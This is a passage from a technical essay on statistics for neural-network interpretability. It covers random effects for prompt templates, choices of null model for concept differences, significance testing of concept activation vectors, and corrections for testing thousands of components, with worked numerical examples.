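A similar problem affects classifiers. Suppose someone trains one on token activations to predict whether the model's final answer will be correct. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation splits the tokens at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so nearly every response has tokens in both the training and test data. Bogdan's classifier easily recognised individual responses, so this one could score well by learning which responses were correct, without finding anything that correct responses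 have in common. Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping all the tokens from a response in the same part. If the claim is meant to hold for new templates, all the prompts from a template also have to stay together.

### Stimuli as random effects

Averaging over tokens accounts only for dependence between tokens in the same prompt. The 100 prompts about cats still came from 10 templates, and a component may respond to a template's wording, so prompts that share a template may not be independent.

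In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called this problem "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell Edmund Coleman's thought experiment behind it. Suppose that people do equally well on nouns and verbs overall, but that some words are easier than others. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs, tests many people on them, and finds that the nouns are significantly easier. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Each result is valid for the words tested and would probably replicate with new participants, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

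Suppose a researcher puts each of five nouns in 200 sentences and does the same with five verbs. If a component's responses to two sentences containing the same word have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 40.8, and the 1,000 noun sentences count as about 25 independent observations.

The standard remedy is to treat the words as a random effect, which means modelling them as a sample from a larger population. Write the activation on sentence $i$ containing word $w$ as

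$$a_{wi} = \mu + b_w + e_{wi}$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the word class, $b_w$ is the part specific to the word, and $e_{wi}$ is the rest. With $W$ words per class and $k$ sentences per word, the activation difference has variance

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_b^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Wk}\right)$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of $b_w$ and $e_{wi}$. More sentences per word shrink only the second term. Treating the words as fixed amounts to dropping the first term. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that this is rarely defensible for language, because there are too many possible words and sentences for any list to be complete.

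The choice of what to treat as a sample can change a result greatly. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) reanalysed brain scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 faces and 3 geometric shapes. The standard analysis treated the people, but not the pictures, as a sample. It found that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded more to faces than to shapes, with a z-score (the effect divided by its uncertainty) of 26. Treating the pictures as a sample too reduced this to 2.8. Across the brain, the number of regions with a z-score above 3 fell from 59 out of 100 to 2.

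One region that dropped out was the fusiform face area, which is known for responding to faces and had a z-score of 31 in the standard analysis. Its response varied so much from face to face that 20 faces and 3 shapes were too few to establish a difference between faces and shapes in general. In another task, which drew its arithmetic problems from a set of over 7,000, the correction reduced the average z-score by only 4%.

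A brain imaging study samples both people and pictures. A study of a single network samples only inputs, which makes the analysis easier. If every prompt is written independently and contributes one value, an ordinary $t$-test across prompts treats them correctly as a random sample. If many prompts share a template or a word, the same test wrongly treats related prompts as independent observations.

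Templates can greatly affect a model's output. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in a list of 15 items. It was right in 61.2% of 500 trials when the question came before the list, and in 88.6% when the list came first. The usual margin of error for the first figure, about 4 percentage points, accounts for the choice of lists but not the choice of wording. These results measure accuracy rather than activations, but they are a good reason not to assume that wording makes little difference.

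If both concepts use the same templates, the researcher can average the cat prompts and the dog prompts within each template, subtract one average from the other, and test the ten differences. The subtraction removes whatever a template adds equally to both concepts. If the template averages for the two concepts have the same variance and a correlation of $r$, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by $1 - r$, compared with using separate templates for each concept. Ten templates still give only ten observations, so writing more templates usually helps more than writing more prompts per template.

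Random effects are unnecessary when the inputs are the whole population. Westfall and colleagues give the example of an experiment that uses all the single-digit numbers. If those numbers appear in sentences, the sentences are still a sample.

### Choosing the unit for the claim

The right unit depends on what the researcher wants to generalise over.

| Claim | What must differ between observations |
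|---|---|
| The component responds more to cats than to dogs in prompts made from this template | The prompt |
| It does so however the prompt is worded | The template |
| It responds more to animals than to vehicles | The animal or vehicle |
| Models with this architecture develop components like this | The training run |

Repeating measurements at a lower level, such as sampling more responses to the same prompt, adds little support for a claim at a higher level, such as a difference between concepts. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats of each question raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. Taking one response per prompt is fine when comparing two concepts over many prompts, because the randomness of the responses is included in the spread between prompts, but it is not fine when each concept has only one prompt. *Within-Model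 vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a single response makes chance variation look like an effect of the prompt.

The last row of the table requires the most compute because each observation is a separate training run. Training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order, and a number called the seed sets both. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different networks, and neuron 512 in one has no particular counterpart in the other. A claim about the architecture therefore needs a summary that exists in every run, such as the share of components with $d$ above 0.5. Each run contributes one observation of that summary, even if the network is tested on a million prompts.

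Baker and Li designed their comparison of sparse autoencoders this way. They trained each configuration 13 times with different seeds, and compared configurations with a permutation test, which reshuffles the labels of whole training runs. With $n$ runs per configuration, the smallest p-value that such a test can give is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

The smallest p-value this test can give is 0.1 with three runs per architecture, 0.029 with four and about 0.0000002 with thirteen. Three runs per architecture can therefore never reach $p < 0.05$, however large the difference is.

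Some of Baker and Li's measurements varied very little between seeds. They divided the difference between configurations by the spread between seeds, so two configurations that reproduced 82.8% and 84.6% of the variance in the activations differed by $d = 16.5$. This value is not comparable with a $d$ based on the spread between prompts.

Researchers usually can't retrain released models, so they study several models instead. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) studied the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. It analysed 57 combinations of ten models and various prompts. A random effect gave each model its own baseline, so that the combinations did not count as 57 separate models. Even the ten models may not be fully independent, because they include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, which come from the same developer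 and may share training data and design choices.

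## Which null model should the difference be compared with?

A p-value depends on a null model as well as on the data, so one difference can have several p-values. Suppose a component's mean activation is 0.4 standard deviations higher on 500 prompts about cats than on 500 prompts about dogs, and every prompt was written independently. An ordinary t-test gives $t = 0.4 \times \sqrt{250} = 6.3$ and a p-value below one in a billion. If the difference is instead compared with the differences that the same component shows between other pairs of concepts, the p-value could easily be 0.31. Both p-values can be correct because they are based on different assumptions about what the component would do if the claim were false.

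Six null models are useful for comparing concepts.

| Null model | What it holds fixed | What a rejection shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The recorded activations and the set sizes | Sampling luck does not explain the difference | Whether the difference is large, and its cause |
| Two halves of one concept set | The concept and the source of its prompts | The same, with a check on the whole procedure | The same |
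| Arbitrary pairs of concepts | The component and the procedure | The difference is unusually large for this component | Its cause |
| A matched control | Topic, length and wording | Those properties do not explain the difference | Any property that nobody matched |
| Random directions with the activations' covariance | The overall shape of the activations | This direction separates the concepts better than most directions do | Whether directions for other concepts do as well |
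| Random weights | The architecture and the inputs | Training contributed to the difference | Whether the effect is specific to this concept |

### Shuffled labels

A permutation test builds its null model from the data:

1. Compute the difference between the 500 cat prompts and the 500 dog prompts.
2. Pool the 1,000 activations and randomly label 500 of them "cat" and the rest "dog".
3. Compute the difference again with the random labels.
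4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times.

If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the size of the real difference and $T_b$ is its size in shuffle $b$, the Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the shuffles that match or exceed the real difference. The same formula works for every null model that a researcher can simulate.

The extra 1s are there because the real labelling is one of the possible labellings. If the labels mean nothing, the real difference is equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$ differences, so it ranks first with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is the smallest p-value the test can give. Without the 1s, the p-value would be zero whenever no shuffle reached the real difference, which would overstate the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the formula with the 1s because it keeps the false positive rate at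 or below the chosen threshold.

For the cat component, the shuffled differences have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/500} = 0.063$. A difference of 0.4 is more than six times that, so probably none of 999 shuffles would reach it, which would give $p = 0.001$.

Unlike a $t$-test, a permutation test doesn't assume that averages follow a bell curve, so it suits a sparse autoencoder feature that is nearly always zero and occasionally very large. It does assume that the shuffled items are independent, so if the prompts for both concepts come from the same ten templates, the researcher should swap the cat and dog labels of whole templates. That leaves only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ arrangements, however many prompts each template has.

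Shuffling the labels breaks every link between them and the activations, including links through prompt length or vocabulary. The null is therefore that the component has exactly the same distribution of activations on cat prompts as on dog prompts. As with the point null, we know before testing that this is false for nearly every component, and a test with a large enough sample will reject it. A permutation test can make the p-value more accurate, but it still tests nearly the same hypothesis.

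### Two halves of the same concept set

Another way to estimate how large a difference sampling alone can produce is to split the 500 cat prompts into two random halves and subtract one half's mean from the other's. Repeating the split many times gives a distribution of these differences. Each half has only 250 prompts, so the differences have a standard deviation of 0.089 and need to be divided by $\sqrt{2}$ before comparison with a difference between full sets.

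The result is usually close to that of shuffling. The two diverge when the concepts differ a lot, because shuffling mixes cat and dog activations and so adds the difference between the concepts to the spread. With equal set sizes, the pooled variance is $1 + d^2/4$ times the variance within a concept, so it is 4% larger at $d = 0.4$ and twice as large at $d = 2$.

Split halves are mainly useful for checking the procedure. A researcher can run her whole analysis comparing one half of the cat examples with the other. Every significant component is then a false positive, and she can check whether the rate is close to the intended 5%. Squair and colleagues identified faulty methods by splitting untreated biological samples in this way.

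The check works only if each unit of observation is assigned whole to one half of the data. In the earlier example, a test that treated tokens as independent flagged 72% of components with no true difference. Splitting the data by prompt would reveal this problem, but splitting it randomly by token would hide it, because every prompt would have tokens in both halves. For the same reason, a claim about all wordings needs a split by template.

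The researcher can also split the cat prompts by source, such as writer or website, instead of at random. Both groups still share a concept, but the difference between them includes any effect of the source. If that difference is as large as the one between cat and dog prompts, the researcher has little reason to attribute the cat-dog difference to the animals.

### Arbitrary pairs of concepts

A researcher can measure Meehl's crud factor in a model by collecting prompts about other pairs of concepts, such as violins and cellos or oaks and pines. She uses the same templates, number of prompts and pooling rule as for cats and dogs, and computes the size of $d$ on the same component for each pair.

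Suppose she has 99 control pairs and 30 of them give a difference of at least 0.4. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + 30}{99 + 1} = 0.31$$

The difference between cats and dogs would appear again in a new batch of prompts, but its size is ordinary for this component. If $d$ had been 1.1 and no control pair had reached that value, the p-value would have been 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 control pairs.

This null model tests whether a difference is unusual compared with the differences between control pairs, so the result does not become significant just because the sample grows. Suppose the component's true values of $d$ over control pairs are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.38. The observed values then have variance $0.38^2 + 2/n$, and only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. The table shows how large $d$ must be to reach $p < 0.05$, assuming many shuffles and control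 pairs.

| Inputs per concept | Against shuffled labels | Against arbitrary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

The weak point is the choice of control pairs. Cats and dogs are similar, so most components probably respond more differently to chairs and thunderstorms than to cats and dogs. Hardly any component would pass against such controls. Pairs about as closely related as cats and dogs make a fairer comparison, but deciding which pairs qualify is a judgement, and a researcher who makes it after seeing the results can pick pairs that give the answer she wants. It is better to choose the pairs before seeing the results and publish the list.

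Reusing concepts across pairs also weakens the test. Fifteen concepts form 105 pairs, but each concept appears in 14 of them, so one unusual concept can distort a large part of the null distribution. Forming 99 pairs that share no concepts requires 198 concepts.

A small p-value here does not identify the cause of the difference. If the cat prompts were much longer than the dog prompts, and the control pairs had no such gap, a component that responds to length would get a small p-value.

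### Exchangeable neurons and concepts

A researcher can derive the null distribution mathematically instead of measuring control pairs and ranking one difference among them. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) does this for single neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept, such as one's grandmother. Knauer and Rodner looked for such neurons using hospital data, with diagnosis codes as the concepts.

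Their null hypothesis is that neurons and concepts are exchangeable, meaning that no neuron has a special association with any concept and no concept with any neuron. The test has four steps:

1. For each neuron and concept, compute the mutual information, which measures how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether the concept is present.
2. Find the share $q$ of all neurons whose mutual information with that concept is at least as high.
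3. Convert the share to a surprisal, $-\log q$, which is large for neurons near the top of the ranking.
4. Divide the neuron's surprisal for the concept by the sum of its surprisals for all $C$ concepts. The result is its selectivity, which runs from 0 to 1.

If the null holds and the scores are independent, the probability of a selectivity of at least $s$ is

$$P = (1 - s)^{C-1}$$

With 20 concepts, a neuron with half of its total surprisal on one concept has $P = 0.5^{19}$, or about two in a million. But the model has 2,304 neurons, and each neuron-concept pair gets two tests, one for its rank and one for its selectivity, for a total of 92,160 tests. Multiplying $P$ by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction) gives 0.18, so even this neuron would not be significant.

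Knauer and Rodner picked the most promising neuron-concept pair for each of four prediction tasks. The pairs for transfer to intensive care (selectivity 0.73) and hospitalisation (0.62) were significant, but those for death in hospital (0.53) and critical outcomes (0.30) were not. They concluded that some neurons are moderately selective, but that none they found was close to a grandmother cell.

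The ranking alone could never have produced a significant result, because some neuron has to come first even in pure noise. With $N$ neurons, the top one has $q = 1/N$, and multiplying by the number of tests, $2NC$, gives $2C$, which is always above 1.

The formula assumes that scores are independent across neurons and across concepts, and Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that neither assumption is realistic. Neurons in a layer share their inputs, and diagnosis codes form a hierarchy. Selectivity also depends on which concepts are listed. Adding a concept that a neuron responds to lowers the neuron's selectivity for all the others, so a neuron may look selective only because the list omits other concepts it responds to.

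### A matched control

An unusually large difference may still be due to something other than the concept. The earlier component that responded only to prompt length had $d = 0.05$ because prompts about dogs were half a word longer on average than prompts about cats. A matched control could be two sets of prompts about dogs, with average lengths of 11.7 and 11.2 words. This control also gives $d = 0.05$, so subtracting it leaves no difference to attribute to the animals.

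In general, the quantity to test is

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} - \Delta_{\text{control}}$$

If all four sets of prompts are independent, equally large and equally variable, the standard error of the difference between the two differences is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single difference. Halving it still takes four times as many prompts.

Testing this quantity against zero has the same problem as before, because no control matches the target in everything. Ranking the target among many matched controls avoids this problem. A researcher could require each of her 99 control pairs to have the same gap in length and vocabulary as the cat and dog prompts, which would combine the strengths of the two null models. Ranking the target against a single matched control is not enough, because the p-value can't be lower than 1/2.

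The choice of control also changes what a component appears to represent. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) trained concept activation vectors (CAVs) for features that dermatologists look for in skin lesions. A CAV is a direction that separates activations on images with a concept from activations on other images. When the other images were random, the CAVs' accuracy was only 50% to 65%. Using images in which a doctor had marked the feature as absent raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but the vectors for opposite features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, became similar to each other.

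Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the opposite features shared a set of "absent" images. Simple geometry supports this explanation. Suppose the mean activations on two concepts and on a control set are vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Subtracting the control mean from each concept mean gives two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), although the concepts have nothing in common. Half of what each direction captures is the absence of whatever is in the control set. Two concepts can therefore appear to share components only because a study compared both with the same control.

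Nicolson and colleagues also built a case where they knew the right answer. They trained a network to recognise simple shapes, using images in which triangles were the only red objects. A standard test then indicated that redness contributed to the network's "striped triangle" prediction. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on colour. The vector for "red" also encoded "triangle". Random control images cannot separate two concepts that occur together, but a control set of triangles in other colours might.

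### Random directions

When a component is a projection onto a direction, it is natural to compare it with projections onto other directions. The obvious method is to draw these directions uniformly at random. But activations in real networks usually vary far more along some directions than others, and most uniformly drawn directions have little overlap with the high-variance ones.

A fairer null uses directions with the same covariance as the activations. To draw one, a researcher takes many recorded activation vectors $a_i$ with mean $\bar{a}$, gives each a random weight $z_i$ from a bell curve, and adds them up:

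$$u = \sum_i z_i\,(a_i - \bar{a})$$

She then scales $u$ to length 1.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, of which 100 have a variance of 100 and the rest a variance of 1. The projection onto a uniformly random direction has an average variance of about 3.4. For a random direction with matched covariance, the average is about 72, so the typical standard deviation is about 4.6 times as large. If differences between concepts follow the same pattern as the activations, raw differences along the matched directions will also be about 4.6 times as large. Comparing a raw difference with uniform directions would therefore greatly overstate how unusual it is. Standardising the differences removes this particular bias.

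Even with matched covariance, random directions are a weak test of a direction fitted to a concept, because almost any direction built to separate two groups of texts would beat nearly all of them. In the earlier example of a concept shift, the concept's own direction had $d = 3.2$, against 0.05 for a typical random one. A stricter comparison would use control directions fitted to other concepts in the same way, with all the directions tested on new inputs.

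### The test for concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and a significance test for them, and the test's history shows how much the null model matters. The paper's method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), measures how sensitive a network's prediction of a class is to a concept, such as the effect of stripes on the prediction of "zebra". This differs from measuring whether activations differ between striped and other images, so the history below is more relevant to the choice of null model than to raw activation differences.

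For each zebra image $x$, the method computes

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's activation vector, $v$ is the CAV for stripes, and $h$ is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activations. $S(x)$ is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move along $v$. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive $S(x)$.

Any set of images gives a CAV, even a set with nothing in common. To screen out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues retrained the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images as the contrast each time. They used a $t$-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5.

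The analyst chooses the number of retrainings, and $t$ grows with its square root. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Twenty retrainings give $t = 0.9$ and a p-value of about 0.4, while 500 give $t = 4.5$ and a p-value of about 0.00001. The retrainings also reuse the same concept images, so they are repeated measurements of one sample of the concept. An arbitrary set of images would give consistent scores too, because its average differs from the average of random images in some fixed way.

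A TCAV score of 0.5 is also a poor estimate of what a meaningless direction would score. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) points out that the part of a network after a late layer is close to linear, so moving along a fixed direction in that layer has nearly the same effect on every input. Almost any direction there would therefore have a TCAV score close to 0 or 1.

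Pfau and colleagues tried the $t$-test on two negative controls that paired a class with seemingly unrelated concepts: aprons with colours, and great white sharks with textures. The test gave a significant result every time, a false positive rate of 100%. They proposed a permutation test that trains CAVs on shuffled concept labels, and a new sensitivity score based on how the class probability changes after a step along the CAV. Together these reduced the false positive rate to 5% for aprons and 13% for sharks before correcting for multiple tests, and to 0% for both after correction.

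The null model accounts for only part of the improvement. The table gives the uncorrected false positive rates for textures and sharks.

| Null model | With the new score | With TCAV's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Uniform random directions | 40% | 80% |
| $t$-test | 93% | 100% |

These rates seem to come from very few tests. Pfau and colleagues mention three textures, four colours and five layers, which would make 15 tests for sharks and 20 for aprons. The 13% rate would then be two false positives, and the 5% rate would be one. We also can't be certain that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks. Even so, a test that always gives a significant result can't distinguish real effects from absent ones.

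Shuffled labels work well here, although for a single component they test a null known in advance to be false, because a CAV trained on shuffled labels is a new direction. If the CAV is the difference between two means, shuffling gives a random direction with the covariance of the pooled activations. Pfau and colleagues used a classifier instead, but the result should be similar. They also scaled every direction to the same length, so the null effects don't shrink towards zero as the number of images grows. Their test therefore compares the concept's direction with other directions shaped by the data, which is closer to testing whether an effect is unusual. This explanation is also consistent with the higher false positive rates for uniform random directions.

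### Why CAV scores vary between runs

More recent work has studied why TCAV scores change from run to run. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images in the contrast set. Experiments with images, tables and text showed the same decrease, but the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as $N$ grew.

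The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity. If an image's true sensitivity is zero, errors in the CAV make its estimated sensitivity positive in about half of all runs, however small the errors are. Averaging the scores from $s$ independent runs divides the variance by $s$, so Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with a modest number of random images each.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends using all the images to train one CAV, because splitting them makes each CAV noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. It also replaces the count of signs with a smooth function of the sensitivity, so that an image with a sensitivity near zero contributes about one half instead of flipping between 0 and 1. Under the paper's model of the noise, one version of this new score has the same mean as the average over several runs and no larger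 variance. The recommendation to train one CAV is for the new score, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier recommendation, which is for the original score.

Neither solves the problem of the null model. A more stable score makes it easier for both meaningful and meaningless directions to pass a $t$-test against 0.5. Another version of the score from Schnoor and colleagues gives the probability that an image's true sensitivity is positive. With enough data, this probability approaches 0 or 1 for almost every direction, because hardly any direction has a sensitivity of exactly zero.

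### Random weights

The last null model keeps the architecture and the inputs but replaces the trained weights with random ones. It tests whether the result depends on training.

A network with random weights can also respond differently to two concepts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 film reviews through a randomly weighted version of BERT, an early language model. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. This is probably because a random network still turns different words into different vectors. Positive and negative reviews use different words, so their activations differ too, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

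The paper then compared the trained BERT with 20 randomly reinitialised copies. For each layer, it averaged the activations within each of 1,000 reviews and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the review's sentiment from that average. Probes on the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but their performance was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random copies at any layer.

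With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$. A layer could reach $p < 0.05$ only by beating all 20, and a single random copy that did as well would raise the p-value to 0.095. A Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random copies for any layer to pass. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers, so the result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

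The same test gave a different result for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Probes on the activations of single words in 500 sentences were most accurate in the middle layers, and only those layers remained significant when compared with the random copies. The effect was also much smaller against the random copies than against a baseline of always guessing the most common label. A random network easily beats that baseline, because many words nearly always belong to the same part of speech and the network's activations preserve which word it is.

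Researchers can also choose which weights to randomise. In a third experiment, on predicting places' coordinates from their names, the paper kept the trained input token vectors and randomised only the layers that process them. This separates what the layers add from what the token vectors already contain. The trained model's final layers predicted the coordinates better than the randomised ones did, so the trained layers had added some information about location.

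A single neuron has no counterpart in a random copy or in a second training run, so the researcher has to compare a summary of the whole layer, such as its largest $d$. Even a clear result would not be specific to cats and dogs, because training affects how a network responds to nearly everything. The same test might give an equally clear result for oaks and pines.

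## How should the threshold change when thousands of components are tested?

Testing a layer with 4,096 components produces 4,096 p-values under any null model, and a threshold designed for one test no longer works. Suppose the components are independent and none truly responds differently to cats and dogs. Each still has a 5% chance of reaching $p < 0.05$, so about 205 will.

Let $z$ be a component's difference divided by its standard error, which is almost the same as $t$ when there are many inputs. Half the time, the largest $|z|$ in the layer will exceed about 3.8 by chance alone, which would give a p-value below 0.0002 in a single test.

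### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of this problem is an fMRI scan of a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared the signal in each of 8,064 voxels during the photographs with the signal at rest.

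Sixteen voxels passed $p < 0.001$, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. After correction for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

Chance alone would produce about eight false positives among 8,064 tests at $p < 0.001$. Finding sixteen is not very surprising, because the standard processing blurs the image slightly, so neighbouring voxels tend to pass or fail together.

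Many neuroscientists relied on thresholds like this one. In a full paper with nearly the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain imaging studies from 2008 had corrected for multiple tests. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 had, compared with 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session. They also noted that researchers used the same fixed thresholds for 15,000 voxels as for 45,000, although testing 45,000 produces three times as many false positives.

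### Bonferroni and the maximum statistic

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. For 4,096 components, the threshold becomes $0.05/4096 \approx 0.0000122$, so a component needs $|z|$ above about 4.37. This keeps the familywise error rate, the chance of any false positive in the whole layer, at or below 5%. The bound holds however the components are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

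This protection greatly reduces statistical power in small samples. With 50 inputs per concept, a component with a true $d$ of 0.5 has about a 70% chance of reaching $p < 0.05$, but about a 2% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold.

Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when components are correlated. In an extreme case, a layer's 4,096 components might be 512 different ones, each copied eight times. There would then be only 512 separate chances of a false positive, so a threshold of 3.89 would be enough, but the Bonferroni threshold would still be 4.37.

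The maximum-statistic method finds the right threshold by shuffling the labels, as in an ordinary permutation test:

1. Shuffle the cat and dog labels of the prompts, using the same shuffled labels for every component.
2. Compute $|t|$ for every component and keep only the largest.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed as the threshold for the real data.

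Shuffling the labels keeps each prompt's activations together, so the shuffled data have the same correlations between components as the real data. Copies of a component have the same $t$ in every shuffle, so they don't raise the maximum. The method needs $t$ because with raw differences, the few components with the widest spread would set the threshold for the whole layer.

### The false discovery rate

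Someone looking for candidates to study further can usually tolerate a few false positives. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the components reported as different. The usual way to control it is a procedure that the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. With $m$ tests and a target rate $q$:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
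2. Give the p-value with rank $k$ the limit $qk/m$.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Report every component up to that rank.

For ten components and a target of 5%, the calculation might look like this.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
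| 5 | 0.021 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | No |

The fifth component is the last one whose p-value is within its limit, so the procedure reports the first five, including the third, whose p-value is above its own limit. Bonferroni would report two components, and an uncorrected test would report six.

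To see why this works, take the fifth p-value, 0.021, as the threshold. If none of the ten components had a true difference, an average of $10 \times 0.021 = 0.21$ would pass by chance. Five passed, so the estimated share of false positives is at most $0.21/5$, or about 4%.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$ for independent tests, and later work extended the proof to some kinds of positive correlation. The guarantee applies to the average over many experiments. When tests are correlated, the share of false discoveries in a single experiment can be much higher. Bradley Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, simulated 1,000 experiments with 3,000 correlated tests each, of which 2,700 had no true effect. With a target of 10%, the share of false discoveries averaged 9.1%, but it averaged 29% in the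 5% of experiments where the z-scores were most spread out.

Discoveries near the cutoff are also more likely to be false than the average discovery. In one of Efron's examples, a set of 56 discoveries had an estimated false discovery rate of 5%, but those at the cutoff had a 19% chance of being false.

### When every component differs, no discovery is false

All of these methods limit false positives, which are reported components whose true difference is exactly zero. The salmon's voxels had no true response to the photographs, so every voxel that appeared active was an error, and the corrections removed them all. In a trained network, hardly any component has a true difference of exactly zero, so a researcher could report the whole layer with a false discovery rate close to zero. The only possible mistake left would be getting the direction of a difference wrong, which becomes rare as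 the sample grows.

The table shows the share of coordinates that pass under each method when its target is 5%. It uses the earlier layer of 4,096 coordinates, in which a concept shift in a random direction gives the true values of $d$ a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Inputs per concept | No correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 29% | 15% | 2% |
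| 20,000 | 70% | 68% | 39% |
| 200,000 | 90% | 90% | 78% |

Even with a Bonferroni correction, very small differences become significant given enough inputs. A component with $d = 0.05$ has an expected $z$ of 1.96, the uncorrected threshold, with about 3,100 inputs per concept. It reaches 4.37, the Bonferroni threshold for 4,096 tests, with about 15,300. The correction therefore has the same effect as collecting a fifth as many prompts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires fewer extra inputs than Bonferroni, because its $p$-value limit rises as more components pass. Once 90% of the layer is significant, the limit is 0.045, close to the uncorrected 0.05.

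Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, faced the same problem when they tested which parts of an input influence a model's prediction. A neural network's output is a fixed function of its whole input, so changing any part changes the output at least slightly, and the null hypothesis of no influence "will always be false". Their test instead swaps part of the input for plausible substitutes and checks whether the original prediction is unusually extreme compared with the resulting predictions. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the new p-values. A correction for many tests is useful only if the null hypothesis could be true for a good share of them.

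*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that correcting for multiple tests solved the problem in the dead salmon study but would not solve interpretability's. It gives a different reason, which is that several incompatible explanations of a network often fit the same recorded activations. The problem in the table remains whether or not that argument is right.

### Efron's empirical null

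One reply is to let the layer itself show how large an ordinary difference is. Efron's *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (2004) starts from the observation that a researcher with one test has to take the null distribution from theory, whereas a researcher with thousands can estimate it from the data. Applied to a layer, the method is:

1. Compute $z$ for every component and plot a histogram of the values.
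2. Fit a bell curve to the central peak, ignoring the tails. Call its centre $\delta_0$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_0$.
3. Rescale every component's $z$ to $(z - \delta_0)/\sigma_0$.
4. Compute p-values from the rescaled values, and apply Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg as usual.

The fitted curve is the empirical null. The theoretical null has $\delta_0 = 0$ and $\sigma_0 = 1$ for components with no true difference, but real data can be far from this. Efron reanalysed a study that compared the activity of 3,226 genes in two groups of breast cancer patients with different mutations. The central peak had a standard deviation of about 1.6. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reported 107 genes under the theoretical null and none under the empirical null.

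The correction can also increase the number of discoveries. In a study of 7,680 genes in men with and without HIV, the peak was too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.75. Switching to the empirical null raised the number of discoveries from 22 to 180.

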